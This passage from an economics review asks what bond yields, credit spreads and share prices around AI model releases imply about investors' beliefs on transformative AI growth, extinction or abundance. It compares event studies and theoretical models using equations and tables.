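The result holds up under several checks. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse four days before the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 1 could itself have pushed yields down, but leaving out any one date makes little difference. Leaving out two or three dates doesn't change the direction of the result, though for some combinations it is no longer significant. The fall in yields at longer maturities remains significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. For releases that shortened the forecast, the estimates have the same sign in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, although the 2024 estimate is based on only three releases.

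#### How good a measure is Metaculus?

The forecast date varies widely from month to month. Andrews and Farboodi give its median as August 2033 at the end of 2024. In February 2025, the median of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) was April 2030. Around the end of October 2025, the page of a related question by Anthony (2020) listed the first question's median as June 2033, and by July 2026 it was November 2030 on Metaculus. A forecast that can shift by three years and back will often move earlier or later around a release for reasons unrelated to the new model. Such errors should usually obscure a difference between the two groups rather than create one.

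The question also covers only one aspect of progress. This may help explain why yields fall after good news but don't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi looked at another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases that shortened the main forecast and by 0.5 points around the other 13, so by this measure even the "bad" releases were, on average, mildly good news.

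The evidence for this explanation is thin. The 2040 forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so almost all the difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. Only two of the "bad" releases date from those years.

### Ruling out extinction and abundance as the only cause

Yields could fall because investors think extinction or unlimited abundance has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi check whether this could explain the whole pattern by comparing a nominal Treasury with an inflation-linked bond that pays on the same date. The ratio of their prices is

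$$\frac{V_{\text{nominal}}}{V_{\text{linked}}} = \left(\frac{1+y_{\text{nominal}}}{1+y_{\text{linked}}}\right)^{-T}.$$

Money is worthless after either extinction or abundance, so a change in their probability leaves this ratio unchanged. For example, if a 20-year nominal bond yields 4.5% and a 20-year inflation-linked bond yields 2%, the ratio of their prices is 0.616. If the annual probability of extinction or abundance drops by 0.1 points, both prices rise by about 2% and the ratio stays at 0.616. If the nominal yield falls by 0.10 points and the real yield by only 0.06, the ratio rises to 0.621.

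The ratio barely moves around AI releases for short maturities but rises for long ones. The rise is marginally significant starting at a maturity of nine years and becomes more significant as maturity increases. Changing beliefs about extinction or abundance therefore can't be the only thing affecting bond prices around releases.

But the ratio also depends on inflation, since higher prices reduce what a nominal bond's payment can buy. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may expect lower long-run inflation after a release, which would raise the ratio by itself. In that case, a lower probability of extinction or abundance could still explain the whole fall in real yields, and lower expected inflation could explain the rest of the fall in nominal yields. The ratio would also move if inflation-linked bonds became easier or harder to sell. So the test rules out a single cause for the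 fall in both yields, but it does not show that investors changed their minds about growth.

Among releases that shortened the forecast, inflation-linked yields fall most at short maturities, which raises another doubt. Investors who had changed their minds only about AI in the 2040s would have no reason to revalue a two-year bond. The fall at short maturities seems more likely to reflect an expectation of lower policy rates, unless investors thought AI might transform the economy within two years.

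### Shares, corporate bonds and trading volumes

Andrews and Farboodi find little unusual movement in Nvidia's share price around model releases. Nvidia sells chips to several of the labs, so its shares might be expected to react if releases change what investors expect of AI. Apart from short periods early in the window, Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 index mostly follow the path they take around random dates, whichever way the Metaculus forecast moved.

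This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because a discount rate 0.1 percentage points lower would raise the value of profits that arrive in 25 years by about 2.5%, and Nvidia's shares can easily move by that much in a day. Good news about a model may also help some companies and hurt others.

Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell around releases that shortened the forecast, as Treasury yields did, so the fall is less likely to be peculiar to government debt. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields widened around releases that lengthened the forecast, so disappointing AI news may have made investors more worried about companies. Trading in Treasuries was no heavier than usual around either group of releases. Prices can change without unusual trading, but there is no sign that bond investors rushed to act on the releases.

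### From forward rates to beliefs

To convert the fall in yields into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates from inflation-linked bonds. They assume that AI begins to affect long-run growth within ten years, and look at forward rates that start ten years ahead and cover the following $n$ years. In their model, the change in this rate around a release is approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \Delta\delta + \gamma\,\Delta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 n\,\Delta\sigma^2.$$

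Here $\delta$ is the annual probability of reaching extinction or unlimited abundance, $g$ is expected annual consumption growth, $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty about that growth, and $\gamma$ is risk aversion. The first two terms shift forward rates equally for every value of $n$, while the effect of uncertainty increases with $n$. A straight line through the estimates for different $n$ can therefore separate the first two terms from uncertainty, because its starting height reflects $\delta$ and $g$ and its slope reflects uncertainty.

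Andrews and Farboodi subtract the average change around all dates in the sample, to remove any general drift in rates. The height is then −0.098 percentage points, lower than almost 99% of what random dates produce. The slope is almost zero, which suggests that releases did not change uncertainty about growth very much. This leaves one equation with two unknowns:

$$\Delta\delta + \gamma\,\Delta g = -0.098.$$

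If the probability of extinction or abundance stays the same and $\gamma = 2$, expected annual growth falls by 0.098/2 = 0.049 points. If expected growth stays the same, the annual probability falls by 0.098 points. Both could also change. For example, the probability could rise by 0.05 points while expected growth falls by 0.074 points.

Andrews and Farboodi chose the ten-year starting point after looking at the shape of the forward rates. They also assume that $g$ and $\delta$ are independent, though they note that more effective AI would probably both raise growth and bring a world without scarcity closer. They describe the assumptions as restrictive and unlikely to hold exactly.

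#### Adding up thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi multiply the fall of about a tenth of a percentage point per release by the number of releases. The unrounded estimate gives a total fall of 2.93 percentage points in the annual probability, or 1.47 points in expected growth.

Both totals are hard to believe. A probability can't fall by 2.93 points unless it starts at least that high or rises in the meantime. An annual probability of 2.93% implies a 59% chance of extinction or unlimited abundance over 30 years, and investors would have had to believe something like this before most of the releases. Long forward real rates were only about 1.5% in January 2023, so if 2.93 points of that came from AI, the baseline must have been about −1.4%. The growth interpretation is also implausible at $\gamma = 2$, because someone who expected growth of 1.8% a year at the end of 2022 would expect only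 about 0.3% after the 30 releases. The total fall in expected growth is less extreme at a higher $\gamma$, about 0.6 points at $\gamma = 5$.

Long yields also rose over these years. In October 2026 the ten-year nominal yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth. Releases could still have lowered yields, but other news would then have had to raise them by several percentage points.

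One reason to distrust the sum is that overlapping release windows can make it count the same change in yields twice. The forward-rate calculation uses simple averages, not the regression that separates nearby releases. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days, so if yields fell by 0.1 points around them, the sum would count 0.2. Subtracting the average change creates an error in the other direction, because most dates in the sample fall inside some release's window and the average therefore includes part of any real effect. It isn't clear which error is larger, so 2.93 points is not a usable estimate of the total change in beliefs.

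A more basic problem is that the revisions keep going the same way. If investors learned that each release made them revise a belief downwards, they should have revised it in advance. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) expected larger moves than usual around releases, but in no consistent direction. They found that the moves were no larger than usual but were consistently downwards. Investors could have been surprised in the same direction for three years, but the same pattern would appear if release dates happened to coincide with other bond market news.

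### How the study changed between versions

The per-release estimate has changed considerably since the first version.

| Version | Releases | Fall in annual probability per release | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 | 0.132 points | 1.98 points |
| September 2025 | 15 | 0.208 points | 3.12 points |
| July 2026 | 30 | 0.098 points | 2.93 points |

Andrews and Farboodi mistakenly based the first figure on data from 2022 to 2025 instead of 2023 and 2024, and they corrected it in September. The July 2026 figure comes from a different calculation, which uses inflation-linked bonds maturing in more than ten years instead of nominal bonds maturing in four to ten years.

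The list of events also changed. The 2026 version drops DeepSeek, which the 2025 versions included. It also moves Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and replaces the release of o1 on 5 December 2024 with its preview on 12 September. Because the windows are measured in weeks, date changes this large give a release a completely different set of yields. All the versions find that yields fall, which supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

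The interpretation in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, has changed more than the direction of the result. In 2025 they concluded that investors had lowered their growth expectations, or thought extinction and abundance less likely, or both. The abstract of the first version suggested that the releases may have fuelled pessimism. When the blog Marginal Revolution quoted the paper's abstract that September, it answered the question in the title with "No".

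The July 2026 version goes further and concludes that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. It still reports the earlier interpretation, but gives equal weight to models in which good news about AI lowers yields while expected growth rises. The Metaculus evidence helps explain this change. In the 2025 data, forecasts for a weaker form of general AI moved earlier around releases, while forecasts for the more demanding form showed no clear change. When the later version splits the releases, it links the fall in yields to those that brought the more demanding forecast forward, so disappointment with AI progress is now a less likely explanation.

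But Andrews and Farboodi use "transformative" in a looser sense. Bond yields can react to AI news even if investors don't expect growth of 30% a year or human extinction.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, secret. Other companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) adds these open-weight models and finds that yields move in the opposite direction when such models are released.

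The sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Björkegren uses 15 trading days on each side of a release, applies a similar regression for overlapping windows, and includes a constant to remove the general trend in yields. The ranges below cover Björkegren's estimates for the days after a release.

| Change in the 30-year yield | After closed releases | After open releases | Difference |
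|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal Treasury | Falls 13–18 basis points | Rises 11–15 | 27–30 |
| Inflation-linked | Falls 7–10 basis points | Rises 7–9 | 15–18 |

The difference between the two groups is the most reliable result, with p-values below 0.01 for nominal bonds and between 0.01 and 0.04 for inflation-linked ones. The rise after open releases is less certain and in some checks is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference is about half as large in inflation-linked bonds, so much of it seems to reflect expected inflation rather than real interest rates.

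When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the average effect is close to zero. That would resolve the puzzle of the implausibly large sum, since rises after open releases would offset falls after closed ones. But when Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fall around releases that shortened the Metaculus forecast, though with less statistical significance.

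The two studies also disagree about whether yields respond differently depending on how a release moved the Metaculus forecast. Björkegren finds no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast forward and those that pushed it back. The mix of open and closed models may explain this. If good news lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, the two effects would cancel in a combined sample. Björkegren's separate estimates for the two groups fit this explanation, but they are extremely imprecise.

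A model's leaderboard score doesn't explain the pattern either, nor does its distance from the best model of the time or, among open models, whether a Chinese lab built it. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI, or that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest. Other market news may also have coincided with the releases by chance, moving yields in opposite directions for the two groups.

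The open releases make it harder to infer timelines from yields. Metaculus forecasts of general AI shift by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so if long yields mainly reflected the expected arrival date of transformative AI, they should move in the same direction after both.

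## Why good news about AI might lower interest rates

A fall in yields after good AI news means lower expected growth only if the smoothing rule is right. In other models, the same fall means investors expect more growth, or expect different people to benefit from it. Andrews and Farboodi discuss three of these and conclude that their data on AI releases can't show which is right. But the models make different predictions about wages, share prices and the cost of insuring government debt, so evidence from outside the Treasury market can count against some of them.

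### Workers who can only buy bonds

The smoothing rule treats the economy as if one person owned and consumed everything, so whoever buys bonds gets richer when the economy grows. In reality, some people own a lot of shares, while others live on their wages and keep their savings in banks or government bonds. The pricing equation still holds for anyone who is free to buy more bonds, but the growth that matters is growth in that person's own consumption, $g_i$. Leaving out uncertainty,

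$$r = \rho + \gamma g_i.$$

With impatience of 1% and $\gamma = 1$, someone who expects to consume 1% less each year will hold bonds at a real rate of 0%, even if the whole economy is growing by 11%.

Caleb Maresca's 2026 model relies on this difference. In passages quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who depend on wages and can't invest in risky assets save more as AI threatens their incomes. They put the money into safe assets, which drives down the riskless rate. In the baseline calibration reported by Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the riskless rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when Maresca assumes AI spreads quickly.

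In such an economy, share owners would want to borrow at 0% and buy more shares. They would keep borrowing until the riskless rate rose again, unless shares were very risky or borrowing was difficult. Workers would also have to stay out of the share market, even though AI shares would be a natural hedge for someone who expected AI to take their job. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who bid up AI shares for a similar reason.

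The model shows that very fast growth and a low riskless rate can occur together. But growth of 11% is well below the 30% that defines transformative AI here, so the model doesn't directly show what would happen to yields in that more extreme case.

### A race to own the AI

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reached the opposite result with a model in which everyone can own capital. When AI arrives, it takes over all human work and raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now supplies it, and each household's share of the AI workers depends on how wealthy the household is at that moment:

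$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\text{average of } (k/K)^{\lambda} \text{ over all households}}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the household's capital and $K$ is the average. If $\lambda = 0$, every household gets one AI worker that replaces its own labour, and the model reduces to the growth case in Chow and colleagues. If $\lambda = 1$, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI workers.

Owning capital therefore brings the usual return plus a chance of a larger share of all future wages. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra return is roughly

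$$p\,\lambda\,\frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\beta^i\,\frac{w_i}{c_i},$$

where $p$ is the probability that AI arrives next year, $c/k$ is current consumption as a fraction of capital, and $w_i$ and $c_i$ are wages and consumption $i$ years from now if AI does arrive. In Maresca's calibration, wages and consumption after arrival are about equal and $\beta$ is 0.99, so the sum is nearly 100. If $p$ is 2%, $\lambda$ is 1 and consumption is a tenth of capital, the extra return is about 20% a year.

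Households respond by saving far more. In the model, they initially save around 80% of output, which lowers consumption to about 3% of capital and the extra return to about 6%. At that point, the loss from consuming even less would outweigh the extra return. Since all households save equally, none ends up with a larger share of the AI workers. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could agree to stop saving so much.

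Lending money doesn't earn a household any AI workers, so lenders demand an interest rate high enough to compensate. The table gives Maresca's first-year rates, using probabilities of arrival fitted to Cotra's forecast and to one from Metaculus.

| | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
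| $\lambda = 1$ | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| $\lambda = 4$ | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The prospect of AI hardly affects the one-year rate unless there is competition for AI workers, in which case the rate at least triples and the return from using capital in production falls as capital accumulates. Maresca concedes that the model's saving rates are extreme and that real households would probably react less.

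The lower bound on the probability of arrival also fails in this model. The bound assumes that, until AI arrives, people value consumption as they would in the baseline world, but in this model they cut their consumption drastically in advance. The model's rate without AI is 2.83%, so a 30-year rate of 12.22% would imply, under the bound, at least a 93% chance of arrival within 30 years. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply only about 65%. If investors are competing for wealth, an analyst who ignores this will infer an earlier arrival than investors expect.

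US real yields of 2% to 3% are far from the rates in the table. Either investors think AI is unlikely to arrive soon, or they don't expect wealth to determine who controls it, or the competition is much weaker than in the model.

The two models differ mainly in what people who fear for their wages can buy. If they can buy capital, they compete for it and rates rise, but if they can buy only safe assets, they bid up bonds and rates fall. Maresca, quoted by Blockworks, describes the models as the two extremes of what theory allows. Many workers own some shares through their pensions, so the real situation is probably somewhere between the two, and yields could rise or fall overall.

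### Rich savers and the construction boom

AI could also lower interest rates by making people with a strong habit of saving much richer. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that the owners of capital get satisfaction from wealth itself as well as from spending it. Their utility each year is $\log c + \theta W$, where $W$ is wealth and $\theta$ measures how much they enjoy having it. When consumption and wealth are both constant, this implies two conditions. The owners spend exactly their income, so $c = RW$, and they are content with a return of $R = \rho - \theta c$. Combining the two gives

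$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}.$$

Caballero does not calibrate the model, so the numbers in this example are invented. If $\rho$ is 4% and $\theta W$ starts at 1, the interest rate is 2%. Doubling the owners' initial wealth lowers the rate to 1.33%, and tripling it lowers the rate to 1%.

AI increases that wealth by doing work that people used to do. Suppose workers receive two thirds of national income before AI. Once companies have installed enough AI to match the human workforce, their share falls to one third, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Wages still end up higher than before AI, because companies also install more of the ordinary equipment that people work with.

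Andrews and Farboodi cite this model as a possible reason for yields to fall on good AI news, but in the model the lower rate comes only at the end of the process. In the June 2026 version, Caballero finds that investors with accurate expectations would never finance the move from an economy with little AI capital to one with a lot. The move happens only if investors overestimate the return on capital for a time. During that period the interest rate equals the return they think they are getting, so it rises while companies are building. If investors become disillusioned too early, the economy returns to where it began and the interest rate does not fall permanently.

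The July version changes how investors form their beliefs, but interest rates still rise first and fall later. Investors in the June version treat their current estimate of the extra return as permanent, while those in the July version start out too optimistic and learn from disappointing results.

Under Caballero's mechanism, good AI news should raise rates for the next few years and lower forward rates for the years after the boom. But Andrews and Farboodi found that inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities around releases that shortened AI forecasts, so the mechanism explains those falls poorly.

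It fits the corporate borrowing boom better. Fund managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) also blame that boom for higher long-term yields. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has described a similar sequence. In remarks quoted by MishTalk, she said that strong investment may have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, and that this could reverse if AI delivers its productivity gains or gives well-off people a larger share of income.

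### Safer government debt

Treasuries aren't completely safe, because the government could default or let inflation erode what it owes. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth improves public finances enough to make Treasuries safer. Treasury yields could then fall even as the riskless rate rises.

The argument starts from budget estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower over the next decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, mainly on pensions and health care, falls by only $43 billion. The deficit widens by $388 billion, less than the $529 billion difference between those figures, presumably because the CBO also expects lower interest rates when growth is slower.

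Faster growth has the opposite effect. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy, because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Health care spending depends mostly on the number of old people. New pensions rise with wages, but existing ones rise with prices, so higher wages take decades to fully affect pension spending.

#### From growth to the value of the debt

Kung and colleagues value the debt like any other asset, by discounting the primary surpluses that will repay it. A primary surplus is revenue minus all spending except interest.

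| Present value | CBO baseline | With 0.1 points more growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Surpluses over the next 30 years | −$12.5 trillion | −$11.2 trillion |
| Surpluses after that | $44.6 trillion | about $44.6 trillion |
| Total value of the debt | $32.1 trillion | $33.4 trillion |

The result is a gain of $1.3 trillion, assuming that real interest rates rise along with growth. If rates stayed the same, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. Kung and colleagues chose the value of the later surpluses so that the baseline total would match the market value of the debt. They do not forecast how the government will turn large deficits into surpluses.

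They give two figures for how far yields would fall if markets fully priced in that gain, 70 and 101 basis points, and don't reconcile them. The gain is about 4% of the debt's value. A 4% rise in price corresponds to a 70-point fall in yields if prices respond like those of a 5.8-year bond, and a 101-point fall if they respond like those of a 4-year bond.

The discrepancy seems more likely to come from mixing different calculations than from a disagreement about maturity, because other figures in the article are also inconsistent. Revenue rises by 1.07% for each 1% rise in GDP in one place and by 1.53% in another. Half a point of extra growth adds $6.5 trillion to the debt's value, or about 20%, but a full point adds 108%. The article gives the 70-point figure directly alongside the $1.3 trillion gain, so it is the better one to use for that scenario.

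Neither figure can apply to large changes in growth. If half a point of extra growth raised the debt's value by 20%, then by the same arithmetic yields would fall by about 3.5 percentage points, more than the entire ten-year real yield in September 2026. Removing fiscal risk can lower a yield only by the amount investors were charging for that risk, which seems unlikely to be anywhere near 3.5 points.

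#### The same yields, opposite beliefs

Kung and colleagues study 17 model releases and find that the ten-year nominal yield fell by 6.6 basis points over the three days around a release and by 9.0 over the fifteen days around it. If an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, the fall of 9.0 basis points implies that investors raised their growth forecast by 0.013 percentage points. The smoothing rule with $\gamma = 2$ would imply that the same fall, if it were entirely in real yields, came from investors lowering their forecast by 0.045 percentage points.

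The fiscal reading is easier to accept because it needs a much smaller change in beliefs. It also fits with Lustig's argument in *America's Risky Debt* (2026) that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries and that Treasury prices fall on bad fiscal news. But it depends on what Congress does with the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Fortune (2026) reports a Yale Budget Lab estimate that AI could fully reverse the rise in the national debt only if the government did not support the workers AI displaced.

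AI may also weaken the link between growth and tax revenue. The US government collects most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If AI moved income from wages to profits, as in the models of Maresca and Caballero, faster growth could raise less revenue than the CBO's estimates suggest. Those estimates also concern small changes. The CBO's baseline already includes about 0.1 points of growth a year from AI, according to the German development bank KfW (2026).

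### Evidence from default swaps and corporate bonds

The simplest fiscal explanation is that investors became less afraid that the US government would default. Credit default swaps, which insure against default, allow a direct test. If reduced fear explains the nine-basis-point fall in yields, the yearly cost of insuring Treasuries should have fallen by about as much. Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of five-year US swaps mostly followed the path it takes around random dates. It made some unusual moves early in the window around releases that shortened the AI forecast, but showed no consistent pattern, even though five-year Treasury yields fell around the same releases. Reduced fear of default is therefore probably not the main cause of the fall in yields.

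This result is consistent with Kung and colleagues' findings. They attribute 39 points of their 101-point fall to lower expected inflation, 44 to a lower term premium and 17 to a higher convenience yield. A swap pays out if the government misses a payment, but not if inflation makes the payment worth less, so swap prices could stay flat while investors became more confident in the public finances.

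The evidence on that version's predictions is mixed. PIMCO, an investment firm, estimates that lower term premiums explain around half of the fall in long yields around model releases, close to Kung and colleagues' estimate of 44 points out of 101. But term premiums would also fall if worried workers or rich savers bought more long bonds.

Lower expected inflation is a weaker explanation. Analysts often estimate expected inflation from the gap between nominal and inflation-linked yields. If good AI news lowers expected inflation by improving public finances, bad news should raise it and widen the gap. Andrews and Farboodi found that the gap instead narrowed at every maturity after releases that lengthened the AI forecast, and only at longer maturities after releases that shortened it. Lower expected inflation also can't explain why inflation-linked yields fell.

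Corporate bond yields are also evidence against the fiscal explanation. If good AI news made Treasuries safer and did nothing for companies, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the gap widened after disappointing releases and narrowed slightly after good news, though the narrowing was too small to distinguish from chance. Kung and colleagues report a tiny widening for the highest-rated bonds in their sample. Neither result is decisive, because many large borrowers are involved in AI, so good news could make both companies and the government safer and leave the gap unchanged.

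### New goods, habits and short-sighted consumers

Interest rates can also fall while growth speeds up if money becomes more useful in the future. Suppose people spread their spending $C$ evenly over $N$ different goods. They get tired of having more and more of the same thing, so the value of an extra dollar depends on spending per good, $C/N$. If the number of goods grows at a rate $n$, the smoothing rule becomes

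$$r = \rho + \gamma(g - n).$$

With impatience of 1%, $\gamma = 2$ and consumption growth of 10% a year, the real interest rate is 21% if nothing new is invented. The rate falls to 1% if the number of goods also grows by 10% a year, and to zero if the number grows by 10.5%. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Scanlon and Trammell on economies of this kind. If AI invents treatments and entertainments that people can't imagine today, they may well want to save for them.

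Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes a related argument by Nicholas Decker. Televisions have become much better as well as cheaper. Decker argues that if future goods cost the same but are much better, a future dollar will buy more satisfaction, so people should save more and interest rates could fall.

The argument holds less generally for improvements in quality than for new goods. If a television of quality $q$ is as good as $q$ ordinary ones, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to $q^{1-\gamma}c^{-\gamma}$, where $c$ is the number of televisions bought. Doubling the quality raises the value of a dollar by 41% if $\gamma = 0.5$, but halves it if $\gamma = 2$, because people already have so much television. The argument is weaker still for inflation-linked bonds. If statisticians count the improvement as a fall in prices, these bonds pay out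 fewer dollars, and the improvement raises real yields just as ordinary growth does.

Habits can have a similar effect to new goods. Suppose people judge their consumption against the standard they see around them and care about the gap between the two. Someone who consumes 100 and is used to 80 has a gap of 20. If consumption rises to 110 and the standard rises to 90, the gap is still 20, so an extra dollar is worth as much as before and the 10% growth has no effect on the interest rate. If the standard rises to 90.5 instead, the gap shrinks to 19.5, and with $\gamma = 2$ the rate is about five percentage points lower than it would be without any growth. Because such a small difference in the standard changes the rate so much, a habit model can fit almost any movement in yields, which makes it a weak basis for inferring beliefs.

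Short-sighted consumers would explain flat yields more easily than falling ones. Someone who plans only two years ahead will not borrow or save because of AI in the 2040s. If most people behave like this and no investors with longer horizons trade against them, real yields will stay near the baseline until growth speeds up. This could explain why yields are low despite widespread talk of imminent AI, but then yields should not react to model releases at all.

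Good news about AI might also lower interest rates by delaying investment. Companies that expect much better technology soon may postpone projects they can't reverse, and save in the meantime. Andrews and Farboodi note that this can lower long-term rates through the term premium. This effect seems unlikely to dominate in AI, because companies are now borrowing heavily to build data centres.

### Observations that could separate the mechanisms

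The opposite moves that Björkegren found after closed and open releases could arise if investors care about who benefits, as in Maresca's 2026 model, because the owner of a closed AI model can keep more of the gain. Better public finances and new goods should matter after both kinds of release, so they don't easily explain a change of sign. Unless the pattern is a coincidence, it is some evidence for a mechanism based on who gains.

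Andrews and Farboodi point out that none of the mechanisms they consider clearly explains why yields fell after good news without rising after bad news. Event studies alone may not answer the question. Data on wages and saving would be more informative, but both change slowly, and economists would need years of data to separate AI's effects from other influences.

The prospect of extinction raises yields in these models too, so low yields are still better evidence against expected extinction than against expected growth. However, an expected boom could offset the rise in yields.

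All entries in the table describe the effect of good news about AI. Some, especially those on spreads, are inferences from how each mechanism works rather than results its author reports.

| Mechanism | Real Treasury yields | Share prices | Credit spreads | Wages | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing rule | Rise | Unclear, as profits and discount rates both rise | No clear prediction | Usually rise with growth | Long real yields rise whenever growth forecasts do |
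| Race for wealth (Maresca, 2025) | Rise sharply, even at one year | Investors accept lower profits on capital | No clear prediction | Go to the owners of AI once it arrives | Saving and short-term real rates rise together |
| Workers who can only buy bonds (Maresca, 2026) | Fall slightly at all maturities | Expected returns rise far above bond yields | Corporate gap probably widens | Fall, or lag far behind growth | Wage earners buy more safe assets as AI improves |
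| Rich savers (Caballero) | Rise during construction, fall afterwards | Rise, then correct | No clear prediction | Rise, but workers' share of income falls | Near forward rates rise while distant ones fall |
| Safer government debt (Kung and colleagues) | Fall if lower fiscal risk outweighs a higher riskless rate | Probably rise | Corporate gap widens; default swaps get cheaper if default risk matters | Have to rise enough to bring in taxes | Yields fall most in heavily indebted countries |
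| New goods | Flat or falling | Probably rise | Little change | No clear prediction | People save more because they expect better products |
| Habits | Can move either way | Can move either way | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Saving depends on how fast other people's consumption is growing |
| Short-sighted consumers | No change until growth speeds up | Little change | Little change | No change until AI spreads | Yields follow current growth and ignore AI news |
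| Found around releases that shortened AI forecasts | Fell, most at short maturities | Little unusual movement | Corporate gap slightly narrower; default swaps mostly flat | Not measured | |

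## Inverting share prices and company investment

Share prices and company investment can reflect beliefs about AI, but both are hard to interpret. Shares seem a more natural place to look than government bonds because they pay their owners more when profits grow, yet faster growth can raise or lower a share price. Managers who build data centres are risking money on demand for AI, but they may do so out of fear as well as hope, as may people who buy AI shares.

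### Growth and the discount rate

Suppose a share pays a dividend $D$ next year, the dividend then grows at a rate $g$ forever, and investors discount it at a rate $k$, which is the riskless rate plus a premium for risk. Adding up the discounted dividends gives

$$P = \frac{D}{1+k} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+k)^2} + \dots = \frac{D}{k-g}, \qquad \frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{k-g}.$$

With a discount rate of 6% and dividend growth of 2%, a share costs 25 times its dividend. If growth rises to 4% at the same discount rate, the share costs 50 times its dividend. Anyone who treats high share prices as proof that investors have faith in AI relies on this calculation.

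The discount rate probably won't stay the same, though. Under the smoothing rule, the riskless rate is $\rho + \gamma g$. If dividends grow as fast as consumption and the risk premium is $\pi$, then

$$k - g = \rho + \pi + (\gamma - 1)\,g.$$

The table assumes impatience of 1% and a risk premium of 3%.

| How the discount rate responds to growth | Price-dividend ratio at 2% growth | Price-dividend ratio at 4% growth |
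|---|---|---|
| Not at all (stays at 6%) | 25 | 50 |
| Smoothing rule, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 33 | 50 |
| Smoothing rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 25 | 25 |
| Smoothing rule, $\gamma = 2$ | 17 | 12.5 |

The effect of faster growth on share prices depends on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which equals $1/\gamma$ in the simplest model. If the elasticity is 2, the interest rate has to rise by only one percentage point for people to accept consumption growth that is two points faster. The discount rate then rises by less than growth, so share prices go up. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same two points of growth require four extra points of interest, so share prices fall.

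In models that separate this elasticity from risk aversion, the elasticity determines the direction. Wachter and Wachter set it to 1 in their analysis of interest rates. A claim on all future consumption is then worth 49.5 times this year's consumption, regardless of whether AI booms are possible or how much investors dislike risk, so nobody in that economy could learn anything about AI from the ratio.

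### What a share price adds to the unknowns

A safe bond pays a fixed amount, but an analyst has to work out what a share will pay. The payout to a company's shareholders in year $t$ is roughly

$$D_t = Y_t\, f_t\, s_t\,(1-\tau_t)\,q_t,$$

where $Y$ is the size of the economy, $f$ is the fraction of it that becomes AI profit, $s$ is the company's share of that profit and $\tau$ is the tax rate. The last term, $q$, is 1 if shareholders still have a valid claim and 0 if they don't. Only $Y$ is directly about economic growth.

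Suppose investors expect a company to earn 250 billion dollars a year from AI a decade from now. They might see a 50% chance that AI profits reach 10 trillion dollars a year, of which this company would keep 5%. They might instead see only a 10% chance of such profits but expect the company to keep 25%. Both beliefs give the same expected profit, so we can't tell from the share price which one investors hold unless the discount factor differs between them.

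Competition affects both $f$ and $s$. If several companies sell equally good models, prices fall towards the cost of running them and customers get most of the benefit. AI could then transform the economy without making its developers very profitable. Much of the profit could also go to companies that don't exist yet, whose shares nobody can buy.

Tax and expropriation are most likely to matter in the scenarios an analyst cares about most. A government that would leave an ordinary software company alone might take control of one whose systems could replace most workers or win a war. If investors expect seizure without compensation in 40% of the worlds where AI becomes that powerful, they will value profits in those worlds 40% less, and the share price will fall even though nobody has become less confident about AI.

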